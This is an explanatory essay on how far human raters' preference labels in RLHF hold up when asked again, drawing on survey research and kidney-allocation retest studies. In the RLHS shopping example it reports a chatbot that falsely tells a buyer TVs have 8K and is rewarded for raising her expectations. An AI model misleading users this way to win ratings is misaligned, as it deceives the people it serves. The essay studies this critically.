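# Asking human raters again: testing whether their preferences hold after new information and reflection

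## Why ask a rater the same question twice

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it for qualities they can recognise but cannot write a rule for, such as whether a summary is helpful or a refusal is tactful. They ask people, known as raters, to compare outputs, then train the system to produce more of what the raters chose. A rater usually judges a given pair of outputs once, on the spot, and rarely learns how any advice in them turned out. Asking the same person again is the most direct way to find out how far that one judgment can be relied on.

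### From a choice to a training signal

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the method to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games. Contractors watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one they preferred, which took three to five seconds on average. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to capture in a hand-written scoring rule.

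Five years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, applied the same idea to GPT-3, a language model built by OpenAI. Their contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to a prompt. Each ranking can be split into pairs, and a preference label records which answer in a pair ranked higher. The developers then trained a reward model on these labels. This second neural network takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that raters would probably prefer. In the last step GPT-3 wrote new answers, the reward model scored them in place of the raters, and a learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3 towards higher scores.

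Some later methods, such as direct preference optimization, train directly on the labels instead of using a separate reward model, so any fault in the labels remains. Developers also increasingly rely on rewards that a program can verify, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation.

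### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from scores to choices and back, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of output A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give even odds. A one-point lead gives A a 73 percent chance of winning, a two-point lead 88 percent, and a three-point lead 95 percent. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score changes none of these probabilities. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points also estimates who will win. During training, each label adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model had assigned to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if that probability was 88 percent and 2.1 if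 it was 12 percent, and the larger penalty moves the scores much further.

Fitting this formula to people who answer once means assuming that each rater already has something like a score for each output before being asked, and that the answer is a draw from fixed odds that depend only on those scores. Because developers pool everyone's labels, it also means assuming that all raters share one set of scores.

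To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor, so the odds come from similar comparisons that other people judged, not from watching one person choose repeatedly. One person's wavering, disagreement between people (their labellers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time) and misclicks all shrink the gap in scores, which makes them impossible to tell apart from the scores alone. Rankings hide wavering further, because someone who ranks nine answers produces 36 labels at once, and those labels cannot contradict each other.

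Christiano and colleagues allowed for some error by assuming a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95 percent. But they used the same rate for every rater and every question. That describes lapses of attention reasonably well, but not a rater who has clear views on most comparisons and no view on a particular one.

People usually defend noisy ratings by saying that errors average out, which is true only if the errors are random. If a fifth of the raters toss coins and the rest lean towards A, A still gets the higher score, but by a smaller margin. Raters who have all received the same false information will not err at random.

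### Three ways to ask again

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which people shopped with a chatbot's help. Suppose a buyer like those in the experiment needs a television with 8K resolution (a very fine picture). The product list does not show resolution, so she has to ask. She sees a false reply that two of the three sets on offer have 8K, and a true reply that none of them does. She prefers the first reply, buys one of the sets it recommends and rates the advice highly.

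The resulting preference label ranks a false answer above a true one. Other buyers with the same requirement and the same two replies would quite likely choose as she did, so a thousand more labels would only increase the false answer's lead. Testing with the same kind of rater wouldn't reveal the problem either. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) warned early on that such a test shows whether the model fits the raters' judgments, but not whether those judgments capture what anyone cares about.

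Liang and colleagues attribute the problem to raters having to predict outcomes. A buyer who rates a chatbot on the spot is rating the value she expects to get from the television, and her expectation rests on beliefs she has just formed from what the chatbot told her. Training on such ratings therefore rewards the chatbot for raising expectations, whether or not the television meets them. Paid raters are in an even worse position because they won't use the product themselves. Ouyang and colleagues at first had their labelers mark outputs as potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs.

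A re-query is any second request for a judgment the rater has already given. There are three kinds, and the example of the buyer can illustrate what each is useful for.

In a plain retest, an interviewer shows her the same two replies a few days later, before the television has arrived, and asks again which is better. She has no new information, so any change in her answer reflects how much her answers vary on their own. Her answer probably will not change, since she still believes the false reply.

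In an informed re-query, the rater learns that the TV has no 8K and then judges the replies again. This tests whether her judgment holds once she knows the facts. Liang and colleagues used this kind of re-query with buyers, who rated a chatbot, found out whether the item met their requirement, and then rated the chatbot again. When the chatbot had been trained on immediate ratings, the buyers' opinion of it dropped markedly.

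A reflective re-query asks the rater to reconsider the replies without giving her new facts about them. The interviewer might ask what she wants from a shopping assistant, or remind her that she once said she would rather hear bad news early. She might then mark down the first reply for not supporting its claim, still without knowing that the claim is false, or she might keep her original judgment. Either answer is evidence about whether her judgment fits her own standards and reasons.

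The last two kinds are harder to separate in practice than in theory. A rater who has just learned that her television lacks the one feature she asked for will reflect a little, whether or not the interviewer invites her to. The two kinds differ in what the experimenter presents to the rater.

### Non-attitudes

Survey researchers doubted single answers long before chatbots existed. In the late 1950s, interviewers asked the same American adults the same policy questions about every two years over a four-year period. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, reported that on a typical question only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

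People's answers from two years earlier predicted their current answers no better than their answers from four years earlier did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the more recent answers should have predicted better. Converse found that a simpler model, in which some people hold fixed opinions and everyone else answers at random, fitted one question almost perfectly. That question was about government against private enterprise in areas like housing and electrical power. If such a mixture led thirteen people in twenty to give the same answer twice, only 30 percent of the public would have an opinion at all, because the other 70 percent would repeat their answer half the time by chance. The model fitted the remaining questions somewhat less well, and Converse allowed for a small third group who had truly changed from one view to the other.

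Converse argued that the wording of the questions could not be the only reason people's answers changed, because people who had brought up the subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the same questions.

A non-attitude is an answer given by someone who has no opinion on the question. Survey respondents give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. People who rate AI outputs have the same motives, and they also have a paid task to finish. In one dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who had scored an identical exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Most preference datasets can't reveal this kind of inconsistency because the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

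The Bradley-Terry formula adds to the problem because it gives the same score gap, zero, to a rater who has weighed two outputs carefully and finds them equal and to a rater who has no view and tosses a coin. When each answers once and has to pick a side, both produce a label that looks the same as a firm choice.

### Constructed preferences

A person's reaction to a question can also be real even if they had no preference before being asked. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) reviewed two decades of psychological research and concluded that people often form their preferences while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. These constructed preferences depend on how the experimenter asks the question.

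The standard demonstration that people's preferences can depend on how they are asked comes from a Las Vegas casino. Players saw two bets, each worth nine chips on average. The first gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. When asked to choose, players split about evenly. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88 percent put a higher price on the second, including 87 percent of those who had just chosen the first. The best-supported explanation is that people focus more on the amounts of money when setting a price and more on the chance of winning when choosing. Economists suspected an artefact and tried hard to make the effect disappear, but they succeeded only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

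Developers of AI systems also ask for preferences in more than one way. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank answers against each other and score them from 1 to 7, and the casino result gives some reason to expect that the two methods will not always put answers in the same order. It is hard to say how strong that reason is, because bets are very different from chatbot replies. Slovic confines the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. That would include advice on a surgical treatment but hardly a choice between a correct summary and a garbled one, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably hold stable preferences when the difference in quality is that clear.

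Constructed preferences can also be short-lived. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they made a decision, then returned to where they had started within a week in one experiment and within fifteen minutes in another. A label collected at the moment of decision may record a preference that the rater no longer has later that day.

Some inconsistent answers can still be used for training. If a rater picks A over B in three contexts out of four, Ghafouri and colleagues are willing to call that a weak preference and train on it. When a rater has a non-attitude, there isn't even a weak preference to recover.

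### Robust and shallow preferences

A preference is robust if the rater would still state it when asked again, after learning the relevant facts and after thinking it over. The relevant facts are those that were already true when the rater first answered. A preference is shallow if repetition, information or reflection would usually overturn it. Nobody can give a rater every relevant fact or unlimited time to reflect, so in practice a preference can only be shown to be robust to the specific follow-up questions the rater was asked. These follow-ups are a way to approximate the rater's considered preference, which is the one they would hold after relevant information and reflection.

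A stable answer is not necessarily a considered one. The buyer will pass a plain retest every week for years if nobody tells her about the resolution. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently but measure something other than what the developers intended. Constructed preferences can also repeat, since the same wording and layout may bring the same considerations to mind each time. Some of the gamblers Slovic describes repeated their contradictory choices and prices so consistently that the experimenters could trade bets with them in a circle and profit every round. Some answers repeat by chance, and if raters answered by tossing a coin, about a quarter would give the same answer three times in a row.

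A changed answer also doesn't show that the first one was shallow. Suppose the TV did have 8K when the buyer asked, but the shop has since replaced it with a cheaper model under the same name. She now prefers a reply that warns her against buying it, though her earlier judgment was sound when she made it. The small group that Converse thought had genuinely changed their minds may have had equally good reasons.

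Even in the original case, where the reply was false from the start, the buyer's underlying wish didn't change. She wanted 8K before she talked to the chatbot, while she was rating it and after the box was open. Her preference label was shallow because it depended on her belief about the television, and when that belief changed, so did her verdict on the reply.

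## What a changed answer can and cannot prove

The buyer changed her verdict because she learned something about the television. Raters also change their answers when they have learned nothing, so a changed answer is weak evidence that new information changed anyone's mind. An experimenter first needs to know how often raters change their answers when they are asked again without new information.

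### How often answers change by chance

Suppose a rater picks A over B with probability p every time she sees the pair, and her second choice does not depend on her first. She can change her answer in two ways. She picks A and then B with probability p(1 − p), and she picks B and then A with the same probability. Adding the two gives the expected flip rate, which is the share of repeated comparisons in which the rater chooses the other option the second time:

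flip rate = 2p(1 − p)

A rater who picks A nine times in ten will flip 18 percent of the time. One who picks A three times in four will flip 37.5 percent of the time, which is a lot for a preference that Ghafouri and colleagues consider good enough to train on. The rate rises to 48 percent for a rater who picks A six times in ten, and to 50 percent for one who chooses at random. The flip rate therefore distinguishes a strong preference from a weak one fairly well, but barely distinguishes a weak one from none.

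If each rater's odds stay the same, chance will change at most half of the answers on average, whatever the mix of raters. So if an experimenter asked about many comparisons and 60 percent of the answers changed, something other than chance must have affected them.

Low flip rates are easier to misread. A rater who remembers her first choice and repeats it will look more consistent than she is, because the formula assumes she makes a new judgment each time.

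### Two readings of 68 percent agreement

Nobody can observe p directly. What an experimenter sees is how many answers matched. Suppose 68 percent did, a figure from an actual retest.

If raters make the same choice 68 percent of the time when asked again, they could be leaning 80 to 20 on every comparison, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. They could also have a fixed preference on 36 percent of the comparisons and toss a coin on the other 64 percent. Half of the coin tosses would match, adding 32 percent to the 36 percent.

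Which of these is true determines whether collecting more labels will help. If everyone leans 80 to 20, each label has a four in five chance of matching the preference, and more labels on the same pair will reveal it. If most comparisons are coin tosses, more labels on those pairs will not reveal a preference, and a developer would do better to find and drop them. In that case, almost half of the matching answers (32 of every 68) would also be luck.

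Asking a third time doesn't help distinguish the two populations, whose answers first differ statistically at the fourth. Three answers to a two-way choice contain three pairs, and either all three pairs match or exactly one does. The share of raters who answer the same way three times therefore depends only on how often two answers match. Since two answers match 68 percent of the time, that share is (3 × 0.68 − 1) / 2, or 52 percent, in both populations.

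| Pattern of answers | Everyone leans 80 to 20 | 36% fixed, 64% coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers match | 68% | 68% |
| Three answers all match | 52% | 52% |
| Four answers all match | 41.1% | 44% |
| Four answers split three to one | 43.5% | 32% |
| Four answers split two to two | 15.4% | 24% |

To detect the small gap between 41.1 and 44 percent, an experimenter would need about 2,300 comparisons, each answered four times (with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference). The way the disagreements split is more informative. A coin tosser splits two against two more often than a rater who leans 80 to 20, whose disagreements usually consist of one stray answer out of four. An experimenter who counted the even splits could tell the two populations apart with about 150 comparisons.

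Real raters are unlikely to fit either column exactly. In *Nonattitudes*, a review of the survey research, Smith (1981) argues that people fall on a continuum from firm attitudes to none. Every balanced population with 68 percent agreement falls between the two columns, so the differences to look for are usually smaller than those in the table. Many raters will also remember their earlier choices by the fourth request.

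All of this assumes that leanings towards A and B are balanced, so that half of the 80-to-20 comparisons favour A and half favour B, and the fixed answers are also split evenly. Without that balance, counting the A's might be enough to distinguish the two explanations. If every comparison leaned 80 to 20 towards A, then 80 percent of all answers would be A. The mixture of fixed answers and coin tosses could produce at most 68 percent, with 36 percent from the fixed answers, if all of them were A, and 32 percent from the coin tosses.

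Balance is automatic when every comparison involves a different pair of outputs and a computer randomly decides which one to call A. When many raters judge the same pair, balance usually fails, and the experimenter should use the extra information.

Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, suggests a way to check a rater's consistency without repeating a question. The rater compares three outputs two at a time, and the experimenter looks for cycles, where the rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This saves money and avoids some of the carelessness of long sessions, but it is a weak test when ties aren't allowed. Someone choosing at random will avoid a cycle 75 percent of the time, and Amidei considers the measure unsuitable for these forced choices. When ties are allowed, random answers pass 48 percent of the time. The criterion also has to be narrow, because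 a rater judging "overall quality" could reward grammar in one pair and fluency in the next.

### Converse's two groups

Converse tested his model, in which some people have fixed opinions and the rest answer at random, on three interviews with the same respondents. Under the model, anyone who switched sides between the first and second interviews must be answering at random, so their second answer should not predict their third. Those who did not switch include both people with fixed opinions and people who repeated their answer by chance, so their second and third answers should correlate. On the question about government and private enterprise, the model predicted a correlation of 0 for people who switched and 0.47 for those who did not. Converse found 0.004 and 0.49.

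That is a remarkable fit, but a population that leans 80 to 20 would also pass the test. If a respondent's odds stay the same, whatever they are, and she switched once, she was equally likely to go from A to B or from B to A. The direction of her switch therefore doesn't show which way she leans and can't predict her third answer, so the correlation among switchers should be zero in any population of respondents with constant odds. If the question is balanced, the correlation among the rest follows from the overall rate of agreement, for the same reason that a third answer doesn't separate the two columns in the table.

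So the test is good evidence that few people's odds changed between interviews, but much weaker evidence that there were only two kinds of people. On other questions Converse found correlations such as 0.07 and 0.35, which would fit the small group he thought had truly changed their minds.

Converse saw part of this problem and conceded in a footnote that his random answerers might instead be people who understood the question and were perfectly torn. But he thought it absurd that a question would leave some people certain and everyone else at exactly 50-50. That is a fair objection to the idea that they were all perfectly torn, but it doesn't rule out that many people lean moderately.

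### Achen's reply

Achen reanalysed the same interviews in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) and concluded that nearly all the inconsistency came from vague questions, not from respondents without opinions. In his model, each respondent has a real opinion, and each answer is that opinion plus a random error.

We can apply the same model to someone rating AI outputs. In this model, her opinion is a position on a line, with A on one side of the midpoint and B on the other. Because the word "helpful" is vague, she reads it slightly differently each time she answers, which moves her position a little at random. If these movements follow a bell curve and her true position is 0.84 standard deviations from the midpoint on A's side, she will pick A 80 percent of the time. If she is asked twice, her answers will differ 32 percent of the time, even though her opinion hasn't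 changed.

Erikson (1979), in *The SRC Panel Data and Mass Political Attitudes*, came to a similar view from the same data. He defined reliability in the standard way, as the variance of people's true positions divided by the total variance of their answers. After he corrected for unreliability, policy attitudes correlated at about 0.84 over four years. Smith puts the uncorrected correlations over two years at 0.3 to 0.5, on a somewhat different measure. Erikson also pointed out that "non-attitude" is strictly a misnomer, because even someone who answers at random has an average position.

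*The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) points out that these corrections treat random variation from any source as measurement error. Suppose a statistician applies a standard three-interview correction to a population in which 36 percent have fixed opinions and 64 percent toss coins. The corrected estimates will show perfectly stable opinions, measured with a reliability of 0.36. The 80-to-20 population gives exactly the same result. High stability after the correction therefore can't show that most people had an opinion to begin with.

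Researchers have tried to decide between the two explanations by comparing how often well-informed people and others change their answers. If the questions are at fault, both groups should change their answers about equally often, but if many people lack opinions, the well-informed should change theirs less. Achen and Erikson found little difference, which supports the explanation that the questions are at fault.

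Freeder and colleagues think those studies measured the wrong kind of knowledge. They followed 475 Americans between 1972 and 1976 and combined each person's answers to four economic questions into a scale. Among the people who knew least about politics in general, scores from the two years correlated at 0.57, compared with 0.67 among those who knew most. But the correlation was only 0.36 among people who could not correctly say which presidential candidate was further left on any of the four issues, compared with 0.88 among those who could do so on all four. It is hard to see why knowing the candidates' relative positions would make such a difference if vague wording were the main problem.

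Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. They leave open whether knowing the candidates' positions makes people's views more stable or whether people with firm views learn the positions. Some people who give stable answers may just be repeating their party's line. Freeder and colleagues also cite analyses of four-interview surveys that favour Converse's explanation over measurement error. This is encouraging because the two explanations begin to make different predictions at four interviews.

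Simpler evidence suggests that some people answer survey questions without having an opinion. Smith reports that on one American survey, 4.7 percent of people said they didn't know where they stood between liberal and conservative. When the interviewer offered "don't know" as an option, 22.4 percent chose it. Some of them may have had a weak view and chosen "don't know" because it was easier, but probably not all of them.

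Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that most people hold several conflicting considerations about an issue, rather than no opinion or one true opinion, and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Someone might resent both undeserved wealth and welfare fraud, and support a guaranteed income on the days when she thinks about the wealth. Leaning 80 to 20 would then describe the mix of considerations in her head, and a changed answer would not be an error.

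This account also explains why a rater's p depends on the question and its context as well as on her. In a Cold War survey experiment, 37 percent of respondents were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73 percent among respondents who had first answered a question about letting American reporters into the Soviet Union.

When people rating AI conversations change their answers, the content they rated may be the best evidence of why. In one dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes because the content, such as a routine greeting, gave no plausible basis for a preference. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences because the rater could reasonably have judged the exchange in more than one way. These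 classifications depend on the researchers' own judgments about the content, and the two scores alone could not have supported them.

### Why an informed re-query needs a control group

Suppose raters prefer reply A by 80 to 20. An experimenter then shows them a note saying that one of A's sources is out of date, and asks again. The note leaves them evenly divided, so p falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

If q is the probability of choosing A after seeing the note, a rater switches from A to B with probability p(1 − q), which is 0.4 here, and from B to A with probability (1 − p)q, which is 0.1. Half of the raters therefore change their answer. Raters who saw no note would have flipped 32 percent of the time anyway, so the note raised the flip rate by only 18 percentage points.

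The experimenter can't work out the 32 percent from two answers by the same people. Zaller and Feldman make this point about their own survey data, in which two interviews were not enough to separate systematic changes of attitude from random ones. The experimenter can measure the 32 percent with a control group, whose members answer the same question again after the same interval but without the note.

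Changes in the control group's answers also reflect everything else that happens between the two answers, such as raters getting tired, hearing the news or becoming more practised at the task. If the experimenter randomly chooses who sees the note, these influences should affect both groups about equally, and any remaining difference between the groups is due to the note or to chance.

Even then, the experimenter can't tell which raters the note persuaded. Someone who switched from A to B might have done so without it. Another rater who chose B both times may have leaned towards A at first, given a stray answer, and then been persuaded by the note.

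### Total flips and net shift

The flip rate counts changes in both directions. The net shift is the share of raters who went from A to B minus the share who went from B to A. In the example it is 40 minus 10, or 30 percentage points towards B, which equals the fall in p. The extra flips came to only 18 points, so they understate the note's effect.

A rater who has the same chance of choosing A each time is as likely to switch from A to B as from B to A. If raters are asked the same question again and their answers vary only at random, the switches in each direction should therefore roughly cancel out. If the imbalance is larger than chance would explain, something affected the raters between the two answers, even though the experimenter added nothing.

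Zaller and Feldman's data show that many people can change their answers while the overall result barely moves. The same Americans said in January 1980 and again in June whether the country should cooperate with Russia or get tougher. Half gave a different answer the second time (counting a middle position and "unsure" as answers), yet support for cooperation only went from about 41 to 43 percent. A poll that interviewed new people each time would have shown almost no change.

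Information can change people's judgments in ways that one of the two measures misses.

| Effect of the information on the chance of choosing A | Total flips | Flips in the control group | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 80% to 50% | 50% | 32% | 30 points towards B |
| Rises from 80% to 95% | 23% | 32% | 15 points towards A |
| Rises from 50% to 80% | 50% | 50% | 30 points towards A |
| Half the raters go from 80% to 20%, half from 20% to 80% | 68% | 32% | None |

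When the information confirms what raters already thought, they flip less than the control group does. When they had no preference and the information gives them one, the flip rate doesn't change, although the effect is as large as in the example with the outdated source. The last row shows the opposite case, in which most raters change their answer but the net shift is zero. This might happen if a note about a reply's political slant attracted some raters and put off an equal number of others.

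An experimenter who combines many comparisons also has to decide beforehand which option the information favours in each. Otherwise a shift towards A in one comparison could cancel a shift towards B in another, even if both were towards the more accurate reply. A net shift only shows that the information moved people, since a false note about A's source would move them just as far if they believed it.

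An experimenter can also easily create a net shift by accident, for example by going back only to the raters who chose a false reply because she hopes to correct their judgments. Any of these raters who change their answer must switch to the true reply. In the balanced 80-to-20 population, 32 percent of them would switch without learning anything. A control group selected in the same way will show the same movement, so the comparison between groups stays fair.

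### A design with three groups

Even in an informed re-query with a control group, everyone who sees the information has already committed to an answer, which may make them reluctant to change it. The experimenter therefore needs a third group that sees the information before answering.

Raters should join one of three groups at random:

- The plain retest group answers, then answers again with nothing added.
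- The informed re-query group answers, sees the information, then answers again.
- The information-first group sees the information and answers once.

Suppose 80 percent of both the plain retest group and the informed re-query group choose A at first. The second time, 80 percent of the retest group choose A, but only 60 percent of the informed group do. The information has lowered A's share by 20 points among people who had already answered. If only 50 percent of the information-first group choose A, the additional 10-point drop suggests that having already answered made people less responsive to the information. Without the information-first group, the experimenter would have mistaken 20 points for the full effect.

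If weeks pass between the two rounds, the information-first group should answer during the second round, so that all three groups have lived through the same events. Its members could judge unrelated outputs in the first round, so that they will be about as tired of the study as everyone else and about as likely to drop out before the second round.

For the main result, the experimenter should compare the share of raters in each group who choose A in the second round, rather than the flip rates. If the information moves p from 0.8 to 0.5, detecting the difference in shares takes about 40 raters per group, while detecting the difference in flip rates takes nearly 120. Flip rates are still worth recording because they can show whether raters moved in opposite directions. The information-first group has no flip rate because its members answer only once.

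## Studies that repeat the question unchanged

Few researchers have asked raters of AI outputs the same question twice. The largest retests come from studies of kidney allocation, in which people choose which of two patients should receive a transplant. Researchers hope to use these choices to build software that helps allocate organs in line with people's values. Each choice has the same form as a preference label, and a model can learn from it in the same way.

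### Ten sessions on the same patients

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited people online and showed them pairs of fictional patients who both needed the one available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs, and participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts about the patients and swapped the patients' positions on the screen to make participants less likely to recognise a pair and repeat their earlier choice from memory.

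They ran the experiment twice, with 19 people in the first analysis and 52 in the second. In the larger study, each of the six pairs appeared twice per session, so a participant who finished every session judged each pair 20 times. Three pairs were easy. In one, patient A would gain 20 years of life and had two elderly dependants, while patient B would gain five years and had none. The other three pairs involved a trade-off, such as a patient who would gain ten more years of life against one who had waited longer and had a dependant.

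Boerstler and colleagues measured response stability, the share of a person's answers to a given pair that favored the patient they chose more often. It averaged at least 99 percent on each easy pair and 86 to 88 percent on the contested ones. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Participants answered both kinds of pair in the same sessions and on the same screen, so careless clicking would have shown up on the easy pairs too.

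Asking the same question repeatedly also helps researchers tell whether a group is split because individuals waver or because they disagree with each other. On one contested pair, participants as a group chose patient A 53 percent of the time, but individuals gave their own usual answer 86 percent of the time, so the split was due more to disagreement than to wavering.

### Why response stability is not a flip rate

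Response stability is the share of a person's answers that match their usual choice, not the chance that they give the same answer twice. Someone who picks patient A in eight sessions out of ten has a stability of 80 percent, but two of her answers drawn at random will differ 36 percent of the time. The chance that two answers differ, or flip rate, is always between one and two times the share of answers that go against a person's usual choice. For the contested pairs, that share was 12 to 14 percent, and the spread of scores across participants implies a flip rate of about 20 percent.

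Response stability also depends on how many times people answer the question. Someone who answers by tossing a coin will score about 59 percent on average over 20 answers and about 66 percent over six, because one side usually comes up more often than the other. A score of 80 percent is therefore less impressive than it looks, especially when it comes from only a few answers.

### What makes people waver

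Boerstler and colleagues found little sign that people changed their answers because of the number of facts to consider. In one of the easy pairs, the patients differed on all five facts, as they did in the contested pairs, and stability was still 99 percent. Haste doesn't explain the changes either, because on each contested pair, answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer on average, for example 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1.

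The best predictor of stability was how strongly the participant favoured one patient over the other. The researchers measured this by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to each participant's choices, which gave a weight for each fact about a patient, and adding up the weights to score both patients. On the contested pairs, the gap between the two scores correlated with stability at 0.43. Some of this correlation is probably an artefact, because the researchers fitted the weights to all of a participant's choices, including those on the repeated pairs. Anyone who answered a pair inconsistently would therefore tend to get a small gap on it.

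Close calls are the most informative comparisons, because when one patient has nearly every advantage, a choice reveals little about how someone weighs years of life against years of waiting. If close calls are also the unstable ones, developers have a problem, because a model has to learn that trade-off from the pairs on which people are most likely to change their minds.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and used the models to predict choices for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two session models of the same person agreed about 80 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for models of different people. Boerstler and colleagues found it surprising that people agreed with themselves not much more than they agreed with other people. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the models of different people were trained on all of each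 person's sessions, while each session model was trained on only one and so contained more error.

Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule, to see how often the session models would disagree even when a participant's way of deciding stayed the same. The simulated participants' session models agreed 89 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for real participants. The researchers take this gap as evidence that real people change how they decide from one session to the next. But a person with constant priorities who occasionally gives a stray answer would also produce session models that disagree. A better benchmark would be a simulated participant with fixed priorities and a realistic rate of stray answers.

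### A larger study of the same kind

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the design with many more people. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results cover only those 404. Sessions were about two days apart, and all five took a little over eight days on average. Each session again had 60 pairs. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, so each participant answered each of them six to ten times. The descriptions now listed eight facts per patient, including past violent crimes and drinking habits before diagnosis.

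Keswani and colleagues report that participants changed their response 6 to 20 percent of the time. According to their formula, this is again the share of answers that differed from a person's usual choice. The flip rate would therefore be between 6 and 12 percent at the low end of that range and between 20 and 40 percent at the high end.

The differences between pairs support the earlier finding about close calls. People were most consistent on two of the repeated pairs, where the patients differed on all eight facts but seven of the facts favoured the same patient. They were less consistent when equal numbers of facts favoured each patient, even on pairs where only four facts differed.

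This time the researchers estimated each person's priorities from the pairs that did not repeat, which avoids the circularity in the smaller study. People's answers were still less stable when the two patients' scores were close. Their answers were also slightly less stable when they took longer to respond, relative to their own fastest and slowest times.

Participants whose choices seemed to depend on many facts gave less stable answers than those who relied on one or two. This is harder to interpret, because a model fitted to random answers will put small accidental weights on every fact, so someone answering at random would also seem to be considering all of them.

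### Steady answers and steady priorities

A person can answer close calls differently from one session to the next while her priorities stay the same. To check whether priorities were stable, Keswani and colleagues trained one model on a person's 60 answers from one session and another on her answers from a different session, then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs. They measured model stability as the rate of agreement corrected for chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

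Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. If answers varied only at random around fixed priorities, the interval should make no difference, so the decline suggests that the priorities themselves drifted a little over a week or so.

The researchers then divided participants at the median of each measure. For this split, they measured model stability as the sum of the agreement between consecutive sessions.

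| | Steady models | Unsteady models |
|---|---|---|
| **Steady answers** | 147 people, who relied more and more on the fact that mattered most to them | 49 people, who also simplified but started out using more facts |
| **Unsteady answers** | 55 people, who used many facts throughout and changed little | 153 people, who used many facts and shifted the weight between them |

The division is rough because the paper's measure adds up each person's scores across sessions. Someone who completed three sessions could count as unsteady just because she has fewer scores than someone who completed five.

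The people in the top row simplified their decisions as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what they thought. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer might want to ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but can't tell from the choices alone which happened.

The researchers also tested how well two models could predict each person's choices. A small neural network based on the Bradley-Terry formula, trained separately on each person's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, but that model made more errors for every group.

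Some of the extra error is unavoidable. If a person goes against her usual choice 20 percent of the time, a model that has learned her priorities perfectly will still be wrong 20 percent of the time. A high error rate therefore does not prove that the model has learned the wrong priorities.

Among people who were unsteady on both measures, models trained on a single session became less accurate on later answers in three of four tests. Stray answers given at a constant rate would not make the error grow, so either these people's priorities were changing or they were answering more carelessly as the study went on.

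About two-thirds of the people who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions, so those who remained were probably more conscientious than most. The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions. Doctors or kidney patients might answer more consistently, or might change their answers on different pairs.

### Accidental repeats in chatbot ratings

Retests of AI outputs are smaller and messier. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones in PRISM, a set of 8,011 conversations that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected from 1,500 people and described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Participants wrote their own prompts and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. Participants sometimes sent the same message twice, got the same reply and rated it again. The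 task took 70 minutes on average, so the two ratings were probably minutes apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of very similar exchanges rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores. They found that 136 pairs, or 20 percent, were inconsistent.

They also report that the median rater was inconsistent on 56 percent of her pairs, and conclude that inconsistency is routine. Both figures can be right only if the more consistent raters contributed far more pairs than the rest, or if the median was calculated without raters who were never inconsistent.

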